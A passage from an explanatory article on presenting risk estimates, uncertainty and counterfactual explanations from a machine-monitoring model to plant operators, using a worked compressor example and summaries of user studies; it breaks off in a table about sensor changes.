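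Poelitz and colleagues say an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues had a similar result, with hedged answers lowering acceptance without raising accuracy. But Kim and colleagues' own 2024 account reported that first-person hedges did raise accuracy, apparently because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The two accounts of that experiment can't both be right, but the puzzle results suggest checking whether a system hedges more often when it is wrong. If a guardrail shows "I'm not sure" as often with its good verdicts as with its bad ones, the operator will override both more often.

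### Dots, frequencies and sets

Writing "a 23% risk" as "of 100 occasions with these readings, about 23 would end in a failure within 24 hours" shows operators what the percentage is of. Rollwagen and colleagues mention an experiment on skin cancer screening in which Cao and colleagues expressed a model's uncertainty as a frequency. This helped people adjust their reliance on the model more appropriately and made them less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe.

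A quantile dotplot shows a whole distribution as frequencies. It might have 20 dots along a scale, each standing for 5% of the probability, so the viewer can count dots instead of judging the width or area of a shape. For the compressor, the scale would show possible values of the risk. All 20 dots lie above the 10% limit, the lowest only just, if the standard deviation in the log-odds is 0.5, but three lie below it if the standard deviation is 1.0.

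Fernandes and colleagues tested such dot plots in 2018 by having people decide when to leave for a bus, with payoffs that depended on the outcome. People made better and more consistent decisions with the dot plots than with a display that showed no uncertainty, and better decisions than with text.

A bus rider needs only one distribution, the possible arrival times. With the compressor, both whether the bearing will fail and the probability of failure are uncertain. An operator who sees 17 of 20 dots above the limit could easily read this as an 85% chance of failure. The plot would need a clear label, and a plant that wants to show only one frequency should choose the 23 in 100.

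A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less sure. In a preregistered randomised trial published by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues in 2024, people without special expertise did tasks such as naming objects in pictures. They were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer. The comparison supports varying the list's length, but doesn't show that a list is better than a percentage.

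A conformal set, like a prediction interval, would rarely help an operator judge whether the bearing will fail, but it is useful for diagnosing what is wrong with the machine. "Worn bearing or loose sensor" gives a fitter two things to check, while a list of eight faults shows that the diagnosis is very uncertain.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. If it is often false, operators start to ignore it (the cry-wolf effect). A likelihood alarm has several levels, so a doubtful case produces a milder warning than a clear one.

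In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarms in a simulated chemical-plant control room. The 44 participants were master's students, not operators. An automatic system checked 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty, and gave either a green light or an alert for each. The students had five seconds to decide whether to click "repair", while also doing arithmetic for another task. They had no other information about the container. After a practice round, the researchers told them how often each kind of alert was right.

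All three alarms gave 68 alerts, but they divided them differently:

| Alarm | Alert | Number of alerts | Share with a real fault | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

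(The levels include the green light, which is why the three-level alarm has two kinds of alert.)

With the plain alarm, the students acted on just over half of the alerts but couldn't tell which ones to choose. If they picked at random among alerts of the same colour, they made about 22 unnecessary repairs with the plain alarm, about 10 with three levels and about 9 with four. Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer wrong decisions with the three-level alarm than with the plain one, and fewer still with four levels. However, they found no significant difference in the number of faults the students missed, which are the errors that matter most in a safety system.

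The extra level may not explain the four-level result. The students treated yellow almost like green, so they may have reduced the four levels to two. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that, in that case, a plain alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

The students were right to ignore yellow, because the experiment penalised a missed fault and an unnecessary repair equally, so acting was the better choice only when a fault was more likely than not. For the compressor, a failure costs ten times as much as a stop. An operator who had learned to ignore yellow would ignore an 18% risk, at an expected cost of 18,000, when a stop costs 10,000. The boundary between two grades should therefore lie where the best action changes. A plant could use yellow for risks from 5% to 10%, with the instruction "inspect at the end of the shift", and red for anything above 10%.

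Wiczorek and colleagues labelled the two milder alerts with the words "potentially" and "probably". Such vague words could work because there were only two, and the students had practised with them and knew the numbers they stood for. An operator who sees a stop twice a year won't have that experience.

### What to put on the compressor operator's screen

Only two of these experiments tested professionals, one with instructor pilots and the other with hospital staff, and neither involved a stopped machine. The evidence is good enough to choose a first design, but a plant would still have to test that design with its own operators.

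The main figure should be the risk for this stop, shown as a frequency beside the limit, since the pilots did better when shown confidence that changed from case to case than when shown overall reliability. Strictly, the figure should be the average risk over the posterior distribution, though for today's stop that is almost the same as the monitor's own figure.

The screen should not show the shaded band. The hospital planners misread it even with an explanation beside it, and here it would rarely change what the operator does. A button can open a sentence that gives the interval and what it means for the decision. The interval belongs on the main screen only when it changes the recommended action.

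The main screen could then show: "Of 100 occasions with these readings, about 23 would end in a bearing failure within 24 hours if the machine kept running. The monitor stops the machine when this number is above 10." The button would open a second message: "Based on past records, the true figure is between 10 and 45, with 95% probability. Keeping the machine off is cheaper anywhere in that range." If there were fewer records and the interval ran from 4 to 68, the second message would have to change: "Keeping the machine off is cheaper on average. Restarting it would be cheaper only if the true figure is below 10."

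## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

The compressor's screen shows the operator that the machine would have kept running if the reading had been 4.7 mm/s. A developer can find that figure with algebra because the monitor's formula is simple. The log-odds have to fall by 1.0, from −1.2 to −2.20, which corresponds to the limit of 0.10.

With the temperature fixed, each mm/s of vibration changes the log-odds by 0.8:

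1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25, so the vibration falls from 6 to 4.75 mm/s

With the vibration fixed, each degree changes them by 0.08:

1.0 / 0.08 = 12.5, so the temperature falls from 75 to 62.5 °C

Both are valid counterfactuals, because the monitor lets the machine run when a developer enters the altered readings. Rounding in the wrong direction can make a counterfactual invalid. At 4.8 mm/s the risk is 0.103 and the machine stays off, so the screen has to round down to 4.7.

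When a model is too complex to solve with algebra, software can find a counterfactual by trial. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, describe a program that changes one input in regular steps from its actual value, keeping the others fixed, until the decision flips. They use the results partly to check straight-line approximations such as LIME's. For the compressor, following LIME's slope of 0.14 per mm/s until the risk falls to 0.10 gives 5.1 mm/s. The correct value is 4.75 mm/s, so an operator shouldn't calculate a counterfactual from such a slope.

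Sometimes no single change is enough to flip the decision. Trying every combination of 200 inputs would take far too long, so most methods treat the search as an optimisation problem.

### The objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard formulation. They were thinking of people such as refused loan applicants, who could learn what would have led to a different decision without having to understand the model. Their method turns training around. To train a model, developers hold the data fixed and adjust the weights. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until this sum is as small as possible:

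λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the actual input, here 6 mm/s and 75 °C.
- x′ is the altered input.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, here the estimated risk.
- y′ is the desired output, here 0.10.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs.
- λ sets how much reaching the desired output matters compared with staying close.

The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend is:

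d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over all inputs k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between its values in the training data and their median. Dividing by it removes the units. Without this step, a vibration change of 1.25 mm/s would count as smaller than a temperature change of 12.5 °C, but would count as much larger if vibration were measured in micrometres per second, because the same change would be 1,250.

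Suppose the compressor's records give median deviations of 0.5 mm/s and 4 °C. Changing only the vibration then gives a distance of 1.25 / 0.5 = 2.5, and changing only the temperature gives 12.5 / 4 ≈ 3.1. The vibration change is the minimal counterfactual, the valid one closest to the actual input. If past temperatures had varied twice as much, the temperature change would have a distance of about 1.6 and would be minimal instead. Which counterfactual is minimal therefore depends on the records and on the chosen distance measure, much as a feature attribution depends on its baseline.

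The software starts with a small λ and raises it step by step. For the compressor, this gives:

| λ | Vibration found (mm/s) | Risk there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 0.231 |
| 100 | 5.63 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 4.92 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 4.77 | 0.101 |

At first, staying close to the original input matters more than lifting the stop, so the best solution is to change nothing. Even the last row isn't a valid counterfactual, because 0.101 is still above the limit of 0.10. The developer has to aim slightly below the limit and then run the monitor on the result to confirm that the stop is lifted.

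With a complex model, the sum can also have several low points, and a search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Wachter and colleagues start the search from different random values and keep the best result. Such a search is unnecessary when the score is linear and the changes are measured by a weighted sum of their absolute values. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) shows that the problem then becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly.

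### Few changes, possible values

If a developer squares the changes before adding them up, as in straight-line (Euclidean) distance, two moderate changes can add up to less than one large one. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives an exact formula for this case, which for the compressor leads to 5.24 mm/s and 70.1 °C. Changing every input is tolerable when there are two, but with 200 the operator could get a list of 200 tiny changes. Adding absolute changes avoids this for the compressor, because the smallest total comes from changing only the input that lowers the score most per unit of distance.

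A search can also return values that make no sense. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give law students an average predicted grade. The data coded race as 0 or 1, and for one student the search changed it from 0 to 2.02. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search proposed raising another student's grade-point average from 3.3 to 4.4, above the top of the usual US scale. This happened because the distance measure ignored how much each input normally varies. With that corrected, the search left the grade-point average at 3.3 and raised the entrance exam score from 30.5 to 33.

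Limits on each value don't rule out unrealistic combinations of values. In image recognition, a change too small to see can make a model label a picture differently. Wachter and colleagues point out that such a change, called an "adversarial perturbation", is itself a counterfactual, and that it seems to work because the altered picture lies slightly outside the range of real ones. Later methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which may require the altered input to resemble many cases in the data. The compressor's second answer, 6 mm/s at 62.5 °C, would probably meet this constraint, since the twin machine is running at 6 mm/s and 60 °C.

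### Changes that someone can make

One of the law-student explanations amounted to "if your exam score was 33.5 and you were white". It shows the developer that the predictions depend on race, but the student can't act on it. Berk Ustun and colleagues responded by restricting which inputs the search may change. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) let users set these restrictions themselves, including a permitted range for each input.

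Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish inputs that can't change, inputs that can change but can't be set directly, and inputs a person can act on. Both of the compressor's inputs are of the second kind. The operator can't set the vibration or temperature directly, but can slow the machine, tighten a mounting or grease the bearing, any of which may affect both readings. Suppose slowing the machine lowers the vibration by 0.7 mm/s and the temperature by 6 °C. The log-odds fall by 0.56 + 0.48 = 1.04 and the stop is lifted, though neither change would have been enough alone. To offer this kind of counterfactual, the plant would first have to measure how each action affects the readings.

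Even among possible changes, people may not prefer the closest one. A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that common measures of a good counterfactual matched users' preferences poorly. The study led to the hypotheses that people weigh a change by how hard they personally find it, and that they prefer round numbers even when these require a larger change.

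### Several answers at once

A single counterfactual may be one that its reader can't use. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, searches for k answers together, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising:

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the earlier objective, with y as the desired decision. But here the loss falls to zero once an answer is past the threshold by a set margin, so making larger changes than necessary does not reduce it further.

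The last term rewards variety among the answers. K is a table with one row and one column for each answer, and each entry is 1 / (1 + the distance between the row's answer and the column's answer). Its determinant, det(K), is zero if any two answers are identical and approaches 1 as all of them move apart. With two answers, det(K) is 1 − K₁₂², where K₁₂ is the entry for the pair.

DiCE averages the scaled changes over the inputs. The compressor's two answers, 4.75 mm/s at 75 °C and 6 mm/s at 62.5 °C, are then 2.8 apart:

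K₁₂ = 1 / 3.8 ≈ 0.26, so det(K) ≈ 0.93

For 4.75 and 4.70 mm/s, both at 75 °C, the distance is 0.05:

K₁₂ = 1 / 1.05 ≈ 0.95, so det(K) ≈ 0.09

The operator would learn nearly the same thing from both counterfactuals in the second pair, so that pair scores worse. Mothilal and colleagues leave the number of changed inputs out of the objective because including it would make the optimisation harder. Instead, they edit the counterfactuals afterwards so that fewer inputs change.

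### Causes between the inputs

So far the search has changed each input as if the others didn't depend on it. Karimi and colleagues use a loan example to show how this can lead to bad advice. The bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings. But suppose people save 30% of what they earn. A $10,000 raise then adds $3,000 in savings, which brings the score to $225,000 ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000).

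Their alternative is to look for the cheapest action and let its consequences follow. This needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each input responds to the others. Suppose that each 1 mm/s less vibration also cools the compressor's bearing by 3 °C, so that temperature = 3 × vibration + U, where U covers everything else that heats it. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out U from the actual readings: 75 = 3 × 6 + U, so U = 57.
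2. Set the vibration to a new value v and leave U alone.
3. Predict the temperature, 3v + 57, and put both values into the monitor's formula.

The log-odds become:

−12 + 0.8v + 0.08 × (3v + 57) = −7.44 + 1.04v

They reach −2.20 at v = 5.24 / 1.04 ≈ 5.04 mm/s, where the temperature is 3 × 5.04 + 57 ≈ 72.1 °C.

Both vibration figures for the compressor, 4.75 and 5.04, are correct. An operator who suspects the sensor needs 4.75, because a faulty vibration sensor changes the reading but not the bearing's temperature. Wachter and colleagues similarly defend their simpler method as suited to finding errors in the data. An operator who asks what would have happened if the machine had really vibrated less needs 5.04. The screen should show which question the figure applies to, for instance by labelling 4.75 "at the same temperature".

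The causal figure is only as accurate as the 3 °C estimate. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that learning a causal model from data requires assuming that no hidden factor drives several inputs at once, which can be unrealistic. For example, a heavier load could raise both the bearing's temperature and its vibration. The two would then rise together in the records even if reducing the vibration did not cool the bearing. If reducing it has no cooling effect, the temperature at 5.04 mm/s is still 75 °C, the risk is 0.12, and the machine stays off.

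The same caution applies to Karimi and colleagues' test on German credit data. For 50 rejected applicants, the older approach recommended actions that took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. The causal equations behind these figures came from fitting straight lines to the data, so the reduction in effort is real only if the equations are accurate.

### When the weights are uncertain

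At 4.75 mm/s the monitor would certainly have let the machine run, but the true risk could still have been above the limit, because the weights in the formula are estimates. The posterior for the log-odds at 4.75 mm/s is centred on −2.20, exactly at the limit, so there is a 50% chance that the true risk is below it.

For a 95% chance, the centre has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below the limit. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5, then:

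required log-odds = −2.20 − 1.645 × 0.5 ≈ −3.02

vibration = (−3.02 + 12 − 0.08 × 75) / 0.8 ≈ 3.7 mm/s

In a real posterior the standard deviation would change with the readings, so 3.7 is a rough figure.

A plant shouldn't adopt 3.7 mm/s as the restart limit without considering costs. Restarting becomes the cheaper choice once the average risk over the posterior drops below 0.10, which happens at about 4.6 mm/s. A limit of 3.7 mm/s would therefore keep the machine off in many cases where running it is the better choice. The explanation of today's stop should still give 4.7 mm/s, because it describes what the monitor would have done.

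### A range instead of a point

The nearest counterfactual sits right at the decision threshold, where a small deviation can undo it. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, look for a whole region in which every point is valid. In the compressor's terms, they minimise d(x, x′) on the condition that:

risk(x′ + s) ≤ 0.10 for every deviation s up to a chosen size

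If the limit on s applies to each input separately, the region is a box, and the explanation can give one interval per input. Take a tolerance of 0.25 mm/s and 2 °C, half a median deviation each. The software alternates between two problems:

1. It finds the nearest input that works for all the deviations on its list. The list starts with no deviation at all, so the answer is 4.75 mm/s.
2. It looks for the deviation that does the most damage. Adding 0.25 mm/s and 2 °C gives 5.0 mm/s and 77 °C, where the risk is 0.14, so this deviation goes on the list.
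3. It solves the first problem again and gets 4.30 mm/s. No deviation within the tolerance now pushes the risk above 0.10, and the search ends.

The explanation would be: "The monitor would have let the machine run if vibration had been between 4.05 and 4.55 mm/s and temperature between 73 and 77 °C."

For this monitor, the lower ends of the intervals only distract, because less vibration and less heat always lower the risk. "At most 4.55 mm/s, at up to 77 °C" is shorter and covers more. Two-sided intervals are useful for models like Sokol and Flach's, where approval switched off and on again as the loan grew. Intervals may also help readers. In a house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), people given interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than people given no explanation, while people given single-point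 counterfactuals did not.

The box doesn't protect against errors in the model's weights. Maragno and colleagues prove that an answer can remain valid under every small deviation in the inputs and still become invalid after a small change in the model. At 4.30 mm/s and 75 °C, the chance that the compressor's true risk is below the limit is about 77%, compared with the 95% calculated for 3.7 mm/s.

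### A distribution of counterfactuals

Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives every possible altered input a probability proportional to:

exp(−η × ℓ(f(x′), y′) − d(x, x′))

Here ℓ is the loss for missing the desired output, and η sets its weight, as λ did. Generalized Bayes replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with an expression built from a loss, so it also works for models that don't supply a likelihood. The prior here is exp(−d), which favours inputs close to the actual one.

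The usual way to find a nearest counterfactual is to minimize η × ℓ + d. The probability is highest where this sum is lowest, so the nearest counterfactual is at the peak of this distribution.

For the compressor, if the temperature is fixed and the loss is zero when the monitor lets the machine run and enormous when it doesn't, the probability is practically zero above 4.75 mm/s, highest at 4.75, and falls exponentially below it. The mean is 4.75 − 0.5 = 4.25 mm/s, and 95% of the probability lies between about 3.25 and 4.75. The peak is at the edge of the valid region, which is why nearest counterfactuals are so fragile.

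With a whole distribution, a developer can choose something other than the peak. The mean leaves some margin here, but it can fail when the valid inputs form separate groups. Sokol and Flach's model, for example, would accept a loan of £663 or £883 but refuse their average, £773. Kinjo also proposes a cautious rule that adds random errors to each candidate and picks the one whose worst results are least bad. Another version mixes the distributions from several equally good models, since an answer from one may fail in another.

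The width of the 95% range above comes from the median deviation of 0.5 mm/s in the distance, so a developer who chose a different scale would get a different range. The range is not a credible interval for anything about the bearing, though it is easy to mistake for one. Kinjo says the prior doesn't describe how the data arise. The account is useful to developers who have to pick an answer, but I see no reason to show operators the distribution.

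### Inputs that change over time

A physical system often fails because of a particular sequence of events over minutes. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) extends the search for counterfactuals to such failures in cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under software control. Its tool, DeCaF, works on simulations and is for engineers looking for the cause of a failed test.

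DeCaF first turns each input signal into a short list of numbers. In one example, a simulated car's automatic transmission runs for 50 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle, each covering about seven seconds, and three describe the brake. The test fails because the engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute. A counterfactual is again a set of changed numbers, but each number now applies at a particular time.

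Simulations are slow, so DeCaF trains a fast model to predict which inputs will pass and uses it to guide the search. It then replays every candidate in the full simulator to check whether the counterfactual is valid. Finally, it generalises the successful candidates into a rule. For the transmission, the rule keeps the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds and at or below 59.3 from about 36 to 42 seconds, and keeps the brake at or above 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.

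An engineer can read and test such a rule, but it comes from a limited set of examples and doesn't prove that every input obeying it will pass. The counterfactual in the example also may not be minimal. Ghazal and colleagues say the engine exceeds its limit within 10 seconds. If they mean the first 10 seconds, the brake and later throttle changes came too late to matter, and a minimal counterfactual would have left them out.

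### Sufficient and necessary causes

A nearest counterfactual gives one way to avoid the outcome, but it doesn't show which conditions would produce the outcome again, and it may include unnecessary changes. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, separate these questions with a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles.

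A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that causes the same crash on an otherwise empty track. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are one such set, and 1, 5 and 6 are another. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full track prevents that crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing 1 and 3 together does. The word "necessary" is a little misleading, since several such sets can exist and removing any one of them is enough.

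The same method applies to the compressor if "removing" a reading means resetting it to its value on a new machine (3 mm/s or 60 °C). Neither reading alone raises the risk to 0.10, so only the two together are a sufficient explanation. Each reading alone is a necessary explanation, because resetting either one lifts the stop.

By contrast, the simpler protection system stops the machine if vibration exceeds 7 mm/s or temperature exceeds 90 °C. At 8 mm/s and 95 °C, either reading is sufficient to stop the machine, so both must be corrected to lift the stop. The nearest counterfactual, 7 mm/s and 90 °C, correctly changes both. A display that shows only "vibration above 7 mm/s" gives a sufficient cause, but a mechanic who fixes only the vibration will see the machine stop again.

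## What do people infer from a counterfactual explanation, and when are they wrong?

The compressor's operator reads that the monitor would have let the machine run if vibration had been 4.7 mm/s. This describes only what the monitor would have done at that one reading. The operator may also conclude that 4 mm/s would have been fine, that vibration was the reason for the stop, or that the bearing will be safe once the reading comes down. Most user studies test whether counterfactuals help people understand a system, and only a few check for wrong conclusions like these.

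### Predicting the system

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do in a new case. Röber and colleagues tested this in their house-price experiment with 236 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform. One group saw only the AI's price for each house. The others also saw an importance score for each feature, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the AI to price it €50,000 lower. (The paper calls the design within-subjects, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so it compares different people.)

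For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's price and any explanation their group received, then estimated the true price. The interval group's advantage over the group without explanations, mentioned earlier, comes from this part. For the next 20, they saw only the house's features and had to guess both the true price and the AI's. No group was significantly better than another at either guess. The intervals apparently helped people use a displayed prediction without teaching them how the AI sets its prices.

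Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they say they "firmly establish the superiority" of intervals. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and point counterfactuals also showed an advantage that fell just short of significance.

Psychologists have also compared counterfactuals with causal explanations in four online experiments about an imaginary app. In the first, 177 people studied 16 of the app's decisions with explanations and then predicted its decisions in 16 new cases. For about half the participants, the app decided whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. For the rest, it decided whether a chemical was safe to handle, using the same numbers under unfamiliar technical names. For example, the counterfactual explanation of a decision might be that a man would have been over the limit on an empty stomach, and the matching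 causal explanation would be that he was under it because he had eaten.

Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but they predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind of explanation. On average they got 66% of the alcohol cases and 56% of the chemical cases right, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyone received explanations, so the experiment can't show how much either kind helped.

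In the second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactuals, but this advantage came from the safe cases. In the dangerous cases, causal explanations worked better. The researchers suggest that an explanation helps most when it mentions the bad outcome. If this also holds for machines, "would have kept running at 4.7 mm/s" is a weak way to explain a stop, and the screen should first show what was wrong. One follow-up analysis is thin evidence for this, but putting the high readings first has no drawback.

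In the last two experiments, with 370 people, the app got every decision and every explanation backwards. People judging alcohol cases found these explanations much less helpful than people judging chemicals did, and they answered from their own knowledge instead of following the app. People judging chemicals had no such knowledge. An experienced mechanic would probably notice the error in a counterfactual where more vibration lifts the stop, but a new operator might not.

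The most encouraging result comes from a game in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). Players had to work out which combination of plants makes a pack of aliens grow, which none of them could have known beforehand. At regular intervals, some players saw their past choices together with a choice that would have led to a better result. These players did better than those who got no explanation and rated the experience as more usable. In a related experiment, Kuhl and colleagues found that requiring counterfactuals to be plausible could make them less useful to players.

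Unlike in the compressor case, the alternative in the game's explanation really would have been better for the aliens, so players were right to treat a statement about the model as advice about the world. A game like this therefore can't show whether people also do so when the statement is true of the model but wrong as advice, which is the mistake that matters most for a machine.

### Satisfaction, trust and persuasion

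People can like an explanation, or follow the advice that comes with it, without understanding the system any better. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects separately in two experiments. Healthy volunteers used a system that advised them on insulin doses while they imagined having type 1 diabetes. One group read contrastive rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 °C and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. Another group read about two similar past situations, one for each dose, and a third got no explanation.

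The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better doses. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected the rules to persuade hardly anyone, because a rule gives no evidence that the advice is correct. They think the explanations failed to improve the doses because each covered a single decision and left out the reasoning and causes behind it. How well people thought they understood the system also didn't correlate with how well they did, as Kuhl and colleagues point out.

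In the last part of the house-price experiment, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to submit their own estimate or the AI's. More accurate answers improved their chance of winning a gift card. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Following the AI was generally sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues never varied the AI's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have stopped following a less accurate one.

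An experiment by Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved understanding among people who knew the subject, but didn't help them judge how far to trust the model. Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) report this result in *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*. Their own surveys compared exact counterfactuals with ones that replace figures with words, such as "pale" for the colour of a beer. People rated how informative, relevant and readable each explanation was, and these ratings tracked a computed measure of its complexity. This is useful for editing a screen, but the ratings don't show whether a reader has understood the system. A plant that only asks its operators whether they like the counterfactuals could give a good score to a display that misleads them.

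### Larger changes and drifting readings

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses the loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. In making this plan, she relies on two properties of the bank's model that the explanation doesn't mention:

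- **Monotonicity:** a larger change in the same direction also works. If she ends up with $20,000, the model should still approve the loan.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the answer still holds if other inputs drift. She will be 34 by then, and her income may have changed.

She may also assume stability around the input, meaning that people in similar positions need similar changes. A complex model can violate all three assumptions. Sokol and Flach's credit model, for example, is not monotone, because its decision switched back and forth between approval and rejection as the loan grew.

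The compressor's monitor is monotone, because every drop in vibration lowers the calculated risk. At a reading of 0 mm/s the formula gives a risk of about 0.2%, but a running compressor always vibrates, so a zero probably means that the sensor has failed. A better monitor would also stop the machine at 0, and an operator who assumed that less vibration is always fine would then be wrong.

The exact values in a counterfactual carry over to other conditions much less reliably than the direction of the change. At 4.7 mm/s, the monitor lets the machine run only up to 75.5 °C; at 76 °C the risk is 0.103 and the machine stays off. An operator who remembers from today that 1.3 mm/s less would have been enough will also be wrong about a stop at 6.5 mm/s and 75 °C, which needs a reduction of 1.75 mm/s.

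The paper also proves, more generally, that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how the model behaves, even if it is valid. Either kind of stability is enough to make the counterfactual informative in this mathematical sense, but the stable region can still be too small to be useful.

As a remedy, the paper proposes an explanation card, a short text from the provider stating which conclusions the reader may draw. In one example, based on old data, a model refuses a loan to someone without savings, and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card says that any larger sum would also work, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also says that housing and other loans make no difference, that a new job or another dependant might, and that similar applicants under the age of 26.5 would get the same advice.

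The provider has to calculate the stable regions to write such a card, but software can then fill in a text template. A card for the compressor could read: "The monitor would have let the machine run at any vibration reading up to 4.7 mm/s, as long as the temperature was no higher than 75 °C. At 80 °C, the vibration limit would have been 4.2 mm/s."

This seems clearly better than the bare 4.7, and it makes the provider responsible for working out what the figure implies. It is still unknown whether readers draw fewer wrong conclusions from a card, because the paper leaves user tests to future work.

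### After the model changes

Developers retrain models as new data come in. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) describes how this can affect a refused loan applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation. The applicant spends months making the recommended change and applies again, but the bank has retrained its model in the meantime, and the new version also refuses the loan.

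The same thing could happen to the compressor's operator. Suppose the plant adds a year of bearing records and refits the formula, and the constant moves from −12 to −11.8. At 4.7 mm/s and 75 °C, the reading in the old explanation, the risk would rise from 0.096 to 0.115, so the monitor would keep the machine off.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period. Ferrario and Loi propose that organisations use the counterfactuals they have already given out when they retrain a model. Both ideas are reasonable for loans, where the main harm is a broken promise to the applicant, but they don't suit a safety system. If new records show that bearings at 4.7 mm/s fail more often than the engineers thought, the plant should keep the machine off, even if this disappoints the operator. The plant can avoid some of the confusion by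 showing which version of the formula each counterfactual belongs to.

### One decision, many counterfactuals

When the screen shows only "would have kept running at 4.7 mm/s", the operator may assume that vibration was the reason for the stop. But the machine would also have kept running with the bearing at 62 °C and the original vibration, or at 5.2 mm/s and 70 °C. The software shows the vibration figure because it was closest to the actual readings under one measure of distance. A mechanic who doesn't know this may look for the source of the vibration and never check why the bearing is hot.

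Showing two or three counterfactuals makes this mistake less likely, as does stating the reasons directly. Stepin and colleagues consider an explanation complete only if it covers both why the system made its decision and why it didn't choose each alternative.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, gave participants nine counterfactuals for a single prediction. An imaginary AI system had predicted that a man called Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. It would have predicted a higher salary if, for example, he had had an advanced degree, owned an office plant or rented a penthouse. No single one of these can be *the* reason for the prediction, but Tešić and Hahn had a more worrying question, whether people would advise Tom to make changes such as buying an office plant in order to earn more.

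### Mistaking the model for the machine

The most dangerous conclusion an operator can draw from a counterfactual is that changing the reading changes the risk. Suppose a technician moves the compressor's vibration sensor from the bearing housing to a stiffer part of the frame. In a short test run, the sensor reads 4.7 mm/s instead of 6. The monitor calculates a risk of 0.096 and lifts the stop, as the counterfactual implied. But the bearing vibrates as much as before and is just as likely to fail, so keeping the machine off is still cheaper.

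If the sensor keeps reading 1.3 mm/s too low after today's restart, then at 75 °C the monitor won't stop the machine until the true vibration passes 6.05 mm/s, where the risk is 24%. Moving the sensor has in effect raised the plant's risk limit from 10% to 24%, though the screen still shows 10%.

The monitor's formula comes from records of bearings whose sensors stayed in place. In those records a low reading usually meant a bearing in good condition, so low readings predicted survival. They no longer do when someone lowers the reading without improving the bearing's condition.

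Few mechanics would believe that moving a sensor repairs a bearing. Other cases are harder to judge:

| What the technician does | Reading afterwards | Condition of the bearing | Should the machine restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a working sensor | 4.7 mm/s | Unchanged | No |
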